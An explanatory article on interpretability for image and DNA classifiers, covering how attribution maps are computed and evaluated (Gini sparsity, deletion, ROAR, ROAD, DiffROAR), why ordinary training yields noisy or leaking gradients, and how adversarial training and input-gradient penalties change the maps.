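# Training neural networks for cleaner attribution maps: regularisation and data augmentation

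## What an attribution map is and how a cleaner one is recognised

An attribution map gives each feature of an input a score for how much it mattered to one output of a model. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the bases in a stretch of DNA. For an image, the scores form a second picture that is bright where the scores are high, also called a saliency map, sensitivity map or heatmap. Engineers use attribution maps to debug networks, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to suggest a diagnosis.

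Attribution maps from ordinarily trained networks tend to be noisy. For example, a map may highlight the eyes of a face but also scattered pixels that seem unrelated to the face. One remedy is a better formula for computing the map. Another is to train the network differently, so that even a simple formula yields a cleaner map. Judging whether a change in training has worked takes care, partly because "cleaner" has several meanings and partly because most existing tests were designed to compare formulas on a single fixed network.

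### Classifiers, losses and changes to training

A neural network classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network is on each example. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. In this example, it is about 0.41 if the correct class has logit 2, and 2.41 if it has logit 0. The training algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, in small steps that lower the average loss.

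Regularisation is any addition to this procedure that favours some solutions over others that fit the labels about as well. Often it is a penalty added to the loss, so that training minimises loss + λ × penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Data augmentation changes the training examples instead of the loss, by flipping, cropping, blurring, masking or blending them. The two overlap, and adding random noise to the training images is commonly called both.

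### Four ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the input gradient. If S_c(x) is the logit of class c for input x, the map is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x,

the amount by which the logit would change per tiny change in each pixel. Some studies differentiate the loss instead. Maps usually show the absolute value, since a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign.

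A gradient is a local quantity, and this can hide a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the input gradient is 0, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (for images, usually a black picture) to the actual input:

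IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property the paper calls completeness.

SmoothGrad starts from a different complaint. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and found that the derivatives at a single pixel swung widely on the way. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point, and proposed

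M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + noise),

where each of the n copies gets fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. About 50 copies sufficed, with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range. In the one-variable example at x = 2, with σ = 1, about 16% of the copies land below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16. The same function at the same input therefore scores 0, 1 or 0.16. None of these is a mistake. They measure different quantities, so "how much it mattered" needs a method attached before it means anything definite.

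Grad-CAM works further inside the network. Convolutional networks, long the standard type for images, hold their intermediate results as a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer and averages it over all positions to get that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero. In the image network VGG-16, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, stretched to the size of the picture. It shows a region, whereas the three other methods give a score for every pixel.

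### What "cleaner" can mean

A map may be cleaner because it concentrates its scores on few features. This is sparsity, and the usual measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, c₍₁₎ to c₍N₎, and compute

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σc) × (N − k + ½)/N.

The score vectors (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 0, 1, 9) both add up to 10. For N = 4, the factors on the right are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The vector (1, 2, 3, 4) gives a sum of 0.0875 + 0.125 + 0.1125 + 0.05 = 0.375 and an index of 0.25. The vector (0, 0, 1, 9) gives a sum of 0.0375 + 0.1125 = 0.15 and an index of 0.70. The index is 0 when all scores are equal and 1 − 1/N when only one score is non-zero, which is close to 1 for an image.

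Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, checked fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Multiplying every score in a map by the same factor leaves the index unchanged, so a penalty that only shrinks all gradients in proportion cannot raise it. Randomly shuffling the map's pixels also leaves the index unchanged, so it does not measure whether the scores are in the right place.

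The index also depends on the attribution method and the pictures. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports 0.54 for input gradients and 0.77 for integrated gradients on the same ordinarily trained network, using small greyscale pictures of clothing. Much of that gap probably comes from the black background, because integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels a score of exactly zero. Because the index varies with method and pictures, *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) compares only its change from one training method to another, which is safer to interpret.

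Stability is a separate criterion. A small change to the input that doesn't change the prediction should barely change the map. Chalasani and colleagues measure this as the largest total change in the integrated-gradients scores over all inputs within a distance ε. Bhusal and colleagues use two measures. The first is the structural similarity between the maps before and after adding random noise to the image. The second, relative output stability, divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits and takes the largest value over nearby inputs, so lower is better.

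These measures can give results that conflict with each other and with sparsity. On the clothing pictures, adversarial training (training on inputs altered to raise the loss) raised the Gini index of input gradients from 0.54 to 0.74 and made the maps more similar under noise, but relative output stability worsened from 11.0 to 13.1. Relative output stability divides by the change in the logits, so a network whose logits change less will score worse even if its maps change by the same amount. Stability can also refer to consistency across training runs. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) measures how much the map for an image changes when the network learns from different data or from another random start.

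Faithfulness is how closely the scores match the effect that altering or removing features has on the model's output. It is the one criterion of the four that concerns whether the map is correct, and a map can be faithful without being sparse at all. Suppose a network outputs the average brightness of 100 pixels. Its input gradient is 0.01 at every pixel, which gives a Gini index of 0, the most diffuse a map can be. The map is still exactly right, because darkening any pixel by one unit lowers the output by 0.01. A map with the whole score on one pixel would have an index of 0.99 and would be wrong about the other 99. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels in a real network's noisy map might be central to its decision.

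Localisation, finally, measures how well a map agrees with human annotations. Annotators draw a box around the object, and the measure is the share of the attribution scores that falls inside it. A cruder version, the pointing game, counts a hit whenever the highest-scoring point lies on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that a network may legitimately use the surroundings. In one of their examples, the map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf beneath it. A localisation measure would penalise that map even though the network may well have used the leaf. If a network relies on the background, a high localisation score would suggest that the map is inaccurate.

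### Deletion and insertion

Most tests of faithfulness remove parts of the input. The deletion test removes an image's pixels or patches in order of attribution score, highest first, and records the model's confidence at each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring pixels or patches first, so a large area is good.

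The weakness of removing pixels is that each one must still take some value, and an image with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than from lost information.

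In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared attribution maps for a classifier trained on breast MRI scans labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Two replaced the patch with black or white, which were outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The third filled it with the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the network's computation, which is possible because the network was a transformer and so processes an image as a set of patches. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random removal order and for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which traces the flow of information between patches.

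| Way of removing a patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The best map beats a random order by 0.009 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking. Anyone who tried only black patches would have concluded that the maps were nearly worthless. Poolpol and colleagues blame the poor separation on the patches' unnatural intensities, but that cannot be the full explanation, because white patches are just as far out of range and still separate Grad-CAM from chance. They also stress that the ranking of methods changes from row to row, but the top two methods are within each other's confidence intervals in every row, so their order is weak evidence.

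In malignant cases, most class-specific maps landed on the lesion, but their deletion scores differed widely, so a plausible-looking map was a poor guide to faithfulness. Averaging Grad-CAM over all three classes raised its deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, so comparing a class-specific map with one that isn't tied to any class is biased. The network was right only 57% of the time, which limits how far the exact figures generalise, though a map can be faithful to a mediocre model. Comparing different networks adds another bias, because some handle masked images better than others, regardless of their maps.

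### Remove and retrain, remove and debias

Hooker and colleagues built ROAR (remove and retrain) to get rid of the mismatch between training and test images:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scoring share of pixels, say 30%, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
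4. Repeat for other shares, with several training runs each, and compare the results with those for pixels picked at random.

A lower final accuracy indicates a better map. Input gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random choice. Classic SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages, although its maps had looked the most coherent to its inventors. Variants that square the noisy maps before averaging, or take their variance, did far better than chance.

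ROAR's retraining makes the test fairer, but the network tested is never the one that produced the map, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a model chose one class over another, makes the stronger claim that scores from a series of retrained models reflect how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than how well it explains the original model. The toy example used to support ROAR illustrates the difference. It has 16 features, of which 4 carry the label, and a deliberately wrong ranking that puts the other 12 on top. Without retraining, accuracy drops quickly as those 12 are removed. With retraining, it holds until all 12 are gone, which correctly shows that the ranking is useless for finding the label. But all 16 features share a common noise term, and a linear model fitted to them can use the 12 to cancel that noise in the 4.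 Some of the quick drop may therefore reflect the original model's real dependence on features that ROAR counts as irrelevant. Redundancy is also a problem, because if two groups of pixels carry the same information, accuracy need not fall until both have been removed.

ROAD (remove and debias) is meant to avoid strange images while keeping the original network. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, and then measures the accuracy of the unchanged network. With a good map, accuracy should fall early when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and late when the least relevant are. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced the test, compared rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining, using this kind of filling. The rank correlation was 0.84 when the most relevant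 pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. These results are a good reason to skip retraining, which takes by far the most computation of any step.

Blurring a map can improve its result on both tests, a weakness that matters especially for training methods that produce smooth maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished maps. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, even though the blur had no access to the network and so could not add information about it. The cause appears to be the shape of the erased regions. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was erased as scattered random pixels, because enough remained around the gaps to recognise the bird. Accuracy was 28% when half was erased as one random rectangle.

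They also give a proof using two pixels. Each pixel's value is a coin flip, and the label equals pixel 1. If a map correctly reports which pixel a given model uses, the test will sometimes remove pixel 2, and the label can still be read from pixel 1. A map that always ranks pixel 1 highest contains no information about the model, but it gets the better score because removing pixel 1 always destroys the label. Song and colleagues recommend keeping these tests and reporting the total variation of the maps, a measure of how much neighbouring scores differ, next to the result. Few studies of training do this. For instance, when Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing layer to adversarially trained networks, the ROAD score of input gradients on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, went from 0.13 to 0.19. If the maps also became blurrier, some of that gain could be an artefact.

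### Tasks with a known answer

All these difficulties come from not knowing which features the network uses. Synthetic tasks get around this because the researcher chooses which features determine the class. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a variant of ROAR, called DiffROAR, and a synthetic dataset. Each image in the dataset has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines, which is irrelevant to it. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. A faithful map should therefore not highlight the pattern, but the input gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks.

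Without the blanking step, the test would be much weaker. Even when we know which features determine the label, a network may rely on some irrelevant regularity. Shah and colleagues could rule that out because their task is so simple. That simplicity also limits the method, since a clear result on two blocks and two digits is only suggestive for photographs. Still, this is the only kind of test discussed here in which a map's failure can't be blamed on the removal procedure.

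### A retrained network is a different network

Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM leave the weights unchanged, so their maps, whatever their faults, describe the original network. Every method that changes training produces a network with different weights, and the cleaner map describes that network rather than the original.

The two approaches are easy to confuse because their results can look alike. Smilkov and colleagues tried both averaging maps over noisy copies of an image and training the network on noisy images. Each made the maps look sharper, and the combination looked best. But averaging changes the map of a given network, whereas training on noise produces a different network. Changing the network can also reduce its accuracy, as happened with class activation mapping, an older relative of Grad-CAM. The method requires a particular final layer, so users of VGG-16 had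 to alter the network and retrain it. Selvaraju and colleagues list the altered network's classification error on ImageNet at 33.4%, against 30.4% for the original. Grad-CAM located objects about as well without changing the weights.

The gap can be much wider. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests on ImageNette, the ordinary network classified 96.3% of images correctly and the adversarially trained one 70.8%. The two networks therefore disagree on at least a quarter of the images, and for those a clean map of the second cannot explain why the first answered as it did. Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity, stability and faithfulness on 1,000 images that every network in the comparison classified correctly. This makes the comparison of maps fair but excludes the images on which the networks disagree. Networks that give the same answer may still do so for different reasons, and a sparser map may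 accurately reflect a network that uses fewer features.

Chalasani and colleagues cite with approval the view of Ilyas and co-workers that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model unless the way the model is trained changes. If an ordinary network does rely on thousands of faint cues, a faithful map of it will not be tidy. Retraining does not help a hospital that wants to know why its present system flagged a scan last week. But a hospital that is still choosing a system might reasonably prefer the network with the cleaner maps, if they are faithful to that network and its diagnoses are accurate enough.

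## Why ordinary training leaves misleading gradients

The loss in ordinary training depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, but the input gradient depends on how the output would change if the input moved slightly in any direction, including directions in which no example lies. This mismatch causes two known faults in input gradients. Part of the gradient is close to arbitrary because no example constrains it. There is also feature leakage, in which the map for one example also highlights places where the evidence lies in other examples. Both faults depend on how the network learned, so a different kind of training could in principle remove them.

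### A direction that no DNA sequence tests

DNA models show the first fault most clearly because their inputs obey an exact constraint. These models usually read a sequence in one-hot encoding, which represents each position with a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. An A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always add up to one, so all inputs at a position lie in a three-dimensional plane within four-dimensional space. The part of that plane with no negative numbers is a simplex.

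Suppose a model's output depends on one position through w_A x_A + w_C x_C + w_G x_G + w_T x_T + b, where a real sequence has one x equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. Adding 5 to each of the four weights and subtracting 5 from b doesn't change the output for any real sequence, because 5 × 1 − 5 = 0. But it raises every entry of the gradient at that position by 5. The two models have the same loss and test accuracy, but their attribution maps look quite different.

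Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the arbitrary part after training. The unit vector perpendicular to the plane is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). They split the gradient G into a part along n and a part within the plane, and keep only the second:

G_corrected = G − (G · n)n = G − μ(1, 1, 1, 1),

where μ is the mean of the four entries of G. The whole correction is therefore to subtract the mean at each position. A gradient of (0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) has a mean of 0.6 and becomes (0.3, −0.1, −0.2, 0). Before the correction all four bases seem to raise the output, which makes no sense when one of them must always be present. Afterwards A is favourable and G is the worst choice. The differences between the entries stay as they were, and these are what a biologist needs, since a mutation swaps one base for another.

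### How much the correction helps

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo measured the benefit on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 bases, in which they planted motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Each sequence's class depended on which motifs it contained, so the correct map was known. They trained four convolutional networks 50 times each from different random starts and compared the resulting maps with the correct ones using three similarity scores. Subtracting the mean consistently improved input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines.

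The 2023 paper calls the improvement substantial. *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), the workshop paper that introduced the method, had called it "quite modest, though very consistent". Geometry favours the more cautious description for most positions. One of the three scores was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. If the gradient makes an angle α with the plane, the correction can raise this score at that position by at most 1 − cos α. This limit is 0.09 at 25° and 0.5 at 60°. At motif positions the angles centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 25°, and most positions with large angles came close to their limit.

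In the later paper, about 5–15% of the positions in each map had angles above 60°, 10–20% above 45° and 20–40% above 30°. Majdandzic and colleagues conclude that the learned functions largely align with the simplex, although nothing forces them to. The figures are weak support for that, since many of these gradients are about as far off the plane as chance would put them. A vector pointing in a random direction in four dimensions exceeds the same three angles 6%, 18% and 39% of the time, because three of the four dimensions lie in the plane.

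The correct map is unknown for real measurements of where proteins bind to DNA. Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 networks as a stand-in, and again found that positions with larger angles gained more from the correction. But averaging also cancels random off-plane components, so the comparison is somewhat biased towards any correction that removes them. The networks trained on real data had similar shares of large angles, which is better evidence that the problem is common outside artificial sequences.

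The correction often makes little visible difference, because many large angles occur at positions with low scores. It also doesn't help with other kinds of noise. For example, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline averages gradients at inputs whose four numbers at each position add up to less than one. Subtracting the mean corrects the direction of those gradients but doesn't change the inputs at which they were computed. *In silico* mutagenesis avoids this problem because it substitutes each base in turn and records the change in the output, so every input is a possible sequence.

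Majdandzic and colleagues also found that larger random starting weights led to larger off-simplex gradients, which suggests that some of the noise is left over from before training. They found that the correction can serve as a penalty during training.

### The same freedom in other data

No such simple equation describes photographs, but they too occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a theorem for the idealised case in which all the training data lie in a flat subspace through zero. A two-layer ReLU network trained on such data can have a large gradient perpendicular to the subspace, and the gradient is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions. This happens because each training step changes the weights of a first-layer unit by a combination of training inputs,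 which has no perpendicular part. The perpendicular part of the weights therefore keeps its random starting value, unless a separate penalty shrinks it.

Shah and colleagues compared input gradients before and after training on four image datasets. They found that the gradients were at least ten times larger after training and uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and concluded that random starting weights played little role in the noise in ordinary image classifiers. This counts against the simplest version of the starting-weights explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the later layers change during training and would amplify and mix any randomness the first layer retained. The result still gave them reason to look for another cause, and they proposed feature leakage.

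### DiffROAR

Their starting point was the assumption behind any map of input gradients, that features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, examines only the top of the ranking. Shah and colleagues compare both ends. For each image they keep the k% of pixels with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero, and do the same with the k% that have the smallest gradients. They then train a new network on each of the two altered datasets and subtract one test accuracy from the other:

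DiffROAR(k) = PredPower(top k%) − PredPower(bottom k%).

PredPower is the best accuracy a network of the given architecture can reach on images altered in that way, estimated by retraining. A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more informative about the class than those with the largest. The results are averages over five runs, with k varied from 5% to 100%.

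| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | Positive at every k below 100% | Positive, and roughly 10–30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected, two hidden layers | About the same as a random ranking at most k | Positive at every k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |
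| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |

After ordinary training, the ranking was worse than random on the photographs, but it was not misleading on the house numbers. Three further architectures scored roughly −5%, 2% and 1% at k = 20% after ordinary training, compared with about 15% after adversarial training. Allowing larger alterations during adversarial training raised the score further on all four datasets. The adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy.

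These scores depend on the dataset as well as on the network. Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case where every feature is positive in one class and negative in the other. Any subset of features is then enough to identify the class, so DiffROAR is zero whichever features the network uses. They say their main limitation is the assumption that retrained networks learn the same features as the original. When they skipped retraining, the ResNets gave the same pattern, but the fully connected networks passed after either kind of training. They attribute this change to the networks' unfamiliarity with the altered images. This is plausible, but the Fashion MNIST result still depends on the choice of test.

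The shape of the mask is another problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* shows that the outline of the removed pixels can reveal the class to a retrained network. If adversarially trained networks have gradients that trace the object, a retrained network could recognise a bird from the silhouette of the surviving pixels, and the DiffROAR score would count this as information in the pixels themselves. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but noise also leaves a visible outline. Song and colleagues showed with random rectangles that a mask's shape can matter even when the mask is unrelated to the class, so differences of 10 or 15 points in DiffROAR could be partly due to mask shape.

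### BlockMNIST

To avoid these uncertainties, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, the synthetic dataset in which each image stacks a digit and an irrelevant pattern in random order. Gradients highlighted both blocks after ordinary training but only the digit after adversarial training.

BlockMNIST-Top is the same dataset except that the digit is always in the top block. Ordinary training on it produced gradients that highlighted the digit and left the pattern dark. The pattern was equally irrelevant in both datasets, so the difference must come from the digit's varying position. When the digit can appear in either block, the network has to stay sensitive to strokes in both, and the gradient for a single image reflects that sensitivity even in the block without a digit. The result also held for other pairs of digits and for all ten at once. Networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top classified only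 about 55% of images correctly when the digit moved to the bottom, which confirms that they had learned to use only the top block.

This is strong evidence for leakage in BlockMNIST. It is less certain that leakage also explains the poor scores on photographs, though it would be consistent with the way objects vary in position between photographs. Position alone cannot account for all the results, because the main digit in SVHN and the clothing in Fashion MNIST both sit near the centre, yet ordinary training passed the test on only one of them.

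### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task. Each input consists of d blocks of numbers:

x = [ηg₁, …, y·u* + ηg_j, …, ηg_d].

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is yu*, where u* is a fixed vector of length 1, and it appears in a block j picked at random from the first half. Every block contains random noise ηg, where g has length at most 1. Blocks in the second half contain only noise.

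The theorem assumes that η is below 1/(10d) and that the network has one hidden layer with infinitely many ReLU units. It concerns max-margin classifiers, which maximise the smallest value of y·f(x) over the data for weights of a fixed total size. Chizat and Bach had already shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it ends at a max-margin classifier. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier for these data whose loss gradient has the same non-zero size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half.

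With d = 10, one number per block and no noise, an input with label +1 might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). On such inputs, the classifier in the theorem amounts to adding the first five numbers and scaling the result. The sum always equals the label, +1 or −1, so every answer is right. But the gradient of a sum is the same for every term, so the map is correctly zero at the last five positions but doesn't show which of the first five held the signal.

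The sum is also easy to attack. An adversary who can change each of the five numbers by 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75 and reverse its sign. A more robust network would respond to each position separately, and only to values beyond a threshold such as one third. Its response at an empty position would be flat, so the gradient there would be zero and the map would show only the signal. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training produces such a network when the permitted change is close to 0.5. They prove that such a network has a gradient only at the signal, but not that training produces one. In experments with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary training gave equal gradients at all five positions. After training against changes of up to 0.35, the gradients singled out the correct position. Both kinds of network classified every test input correctly.

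The two solutions agree on every input in the dataset, so here too the data only partly determine the gradient. A systematic preference for large margins determines the rest, whereas in the DNA models it was mostly chance. The theorem shows only that one such classifier exists and does not rule out other max-margin classifiers. Real networks are also neither infinitely wide nor trained to convergence.

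### Is the map wrong, or the network?

In the example with ten numbers, the gradient at an empty position correctly indicates that a small positive number there would raise the output. It misleads only readers who take a high score to mean that the evidence is present at that position. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage reflects such hypothetical changes, but warn that people could easily misread the map as evidence that the pattern mattered.

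Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give the correct attribution for this example, because it multiplies each score by the input and the empty positions contain zeros. But the irrelevant block in BlockMNIST contains a pattern, and integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods all highlighted it after ordinary training. One of the three was occlusion, which covers a patch of the image and records the change in the output, without using gradients. Occlusion highlighted the pattern, so covering it must have changed the output at least slightly, even though blanking the whole block almost never changed the predicted class. Some of the leakage therefore seems to come from a real but small dependence of the network on the pattern.

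Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, treat leakage as a fault of the network in this sense. They measure it as the square root of the summed squares of the integrated-gradients scores on the irrelevant block, averaged over images. The table gives their results on BlockMNIST, with robust accuracy measured under an attack that limits the total squared change to the image.

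| Training | Leakage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.66 | 99.1% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.32 | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Adversarial, multi-step attack | 2.31 | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.46 | 94.6% | 83.5% |
| Smooth activation function | 3.53 | 98.5% | 68.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 4.26 | 98.5% | 80.1% |
| Their own penalty | 2.26 | 93.1% | 85.4% |

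The input-gradient penalty and one-step adversarial training both made the network more robust but barely reduced leakage, so robustness alone is not enough. Penalising curvature made leakage worse, which is evidence that curvature is not its cause. Multi-step adversarial training cut leakage by 37%, a smaller improvement than the clean maps of Shah and colleagues would suggest. Yang and colleagues propose penalising the gradient of all the logits combined (the logarithm of their summed exponentials), because penalising one class's logit can leave the network sensitive to features that matter for other classes. This penalty gave the lowest leakage by a narrow margin, but it lowered clean accuracy by six points, while multi-step adversarial training barely lowered it. The leakage measure also does not account for how high the scores on the digit are, so a network whose outputs vary less overall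 could score better even if its map were no better placed.

Full retraining may not be necessary either. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit one layer of a trained network so that an image containing the unwanted feature produces the same internal activations as a cleaned copy. They report that one cleaned example can be enough. Someone must know which feature is irrelevant and remove it from an image, which is simple in BlockMNIST and often hard in a photograph.

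## Penalising the input gradient

If the ordinary loss leaves part of the input gradient undetermined, the obvious remedy is to add the gradient to the loss. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun described this method, which they called double backpropagation, in 1992. Their aim was to improve accuracy on new examples rather than attribution maps. Researchers have since rediscovered the method several times, most often as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

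For an example x with label y, the objective is

L(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂²,

where L is the usual loss and the second term is λ times the sum of the squared derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. This is an L2 penalty. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the derivatives instead. One training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of images forward through the network and compute the loss.
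2. Differentiate the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the input gradient.
3. Add the penalty to the loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights and update them.

Step 4 differentiates the calculation made in step 2, hence the name. Drucker and LeCun worked out these second derivatives by hand, which limited them to small networks. Current software does it in a few lines of code, but the extra differentiation still takes time. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, measured slightly more than twice the ordinary time per batch, compared with about three times for adversarial training. Training also needs more memory, because the software must keep the intermediate results of the backward pass as well. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) lists numerical overflow in small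 models as another drawback, and proposes tracking the derivatives layer by layer during the forward pass instead.

### One strong and one weak feature

A logistic model with two features shows what the two penalties do. The model gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)), and the gradient of its loss is

∇ₓL = (p − y)w,

with y equal to 1 or 0. Every map is therefore the weight vector multiplied by the error on that example. The L2 penalty is λ(p − y)²(w₁² + w₂²) and the L1 penalty is λ|p − y|(|w₁| + |w₂|). For a given error, the L2 penalty pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size, so the pull dies away as the weight gets small. The L1 penalty pulls on a small weight as hard as on a large one.

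Suppose the two classes are equally common and each feature is either +1 or −1. The strong feature agrees with the class in 90% of cases and the weak one in 60%, independently of each other. Minimising the average objective gives these weights:

| Training | Strong feature | Weak feature | Gini index of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.3 | 1.55 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
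| L1 penalty, λ = 0.3 | 2.12 | 0 | 0.50 |

The L2 penalty shrinks both weights, so the map becomes fainter but hardly sparser. The L1 penalty removes the weak feature and leaves the strong one nearly intact, which gives the highest index possible with two features. All three models predict the same class for every input, because the strong feature always outweighs the weak one, and each map accurately describes its own model. The L1 model's map is sparser because the model does not use the weak feature, although that feature provided real evidence about the class.

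### Which gradient to penalise

The factor p − y has an awkward consequence. If the correct class is 1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.99, the error is −0.01, and the L2 penalty on that example is λ times one ten-thousandth of the squared weights. The penalty therefore fades as the fit improves. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, proved that the same holds for any network with a softmax output:

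∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y),

where p and y are now lists with one entry per class, and each row of the matrix J is the input gradient of one logit. A confident network can have a tiny loss gradient even if the gradients of its logits are large and noisy, and most attribution maps show the gradient of a logit.

Drucker and LeCun knew that their penalty does little once the network classifies well. A large λ partly compensates for this. On 2,000 handwritten digits, Varga and colleagues got their best results with λ = 50 for the loss-gradient penalty, but between 0.01 and 0.05 for a penalty on the logits. The loss-gradient penalty was also more sensitive to λ, probably because it can vanish too early or too late in training.

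Penalising the logits directly avoids the problem, but computing all of J takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Varga and colleagues instead draw a random number r_k for each class k and penalise the gradient of the sum Σ r_k z_k, where z_k is the logit of class k. The squared length of this gradient, averaged over many draws, equals the sum of the squared entries of J. Accuracy on the digits was 97.79% with this shortcut and 97.76% with the full calculation.

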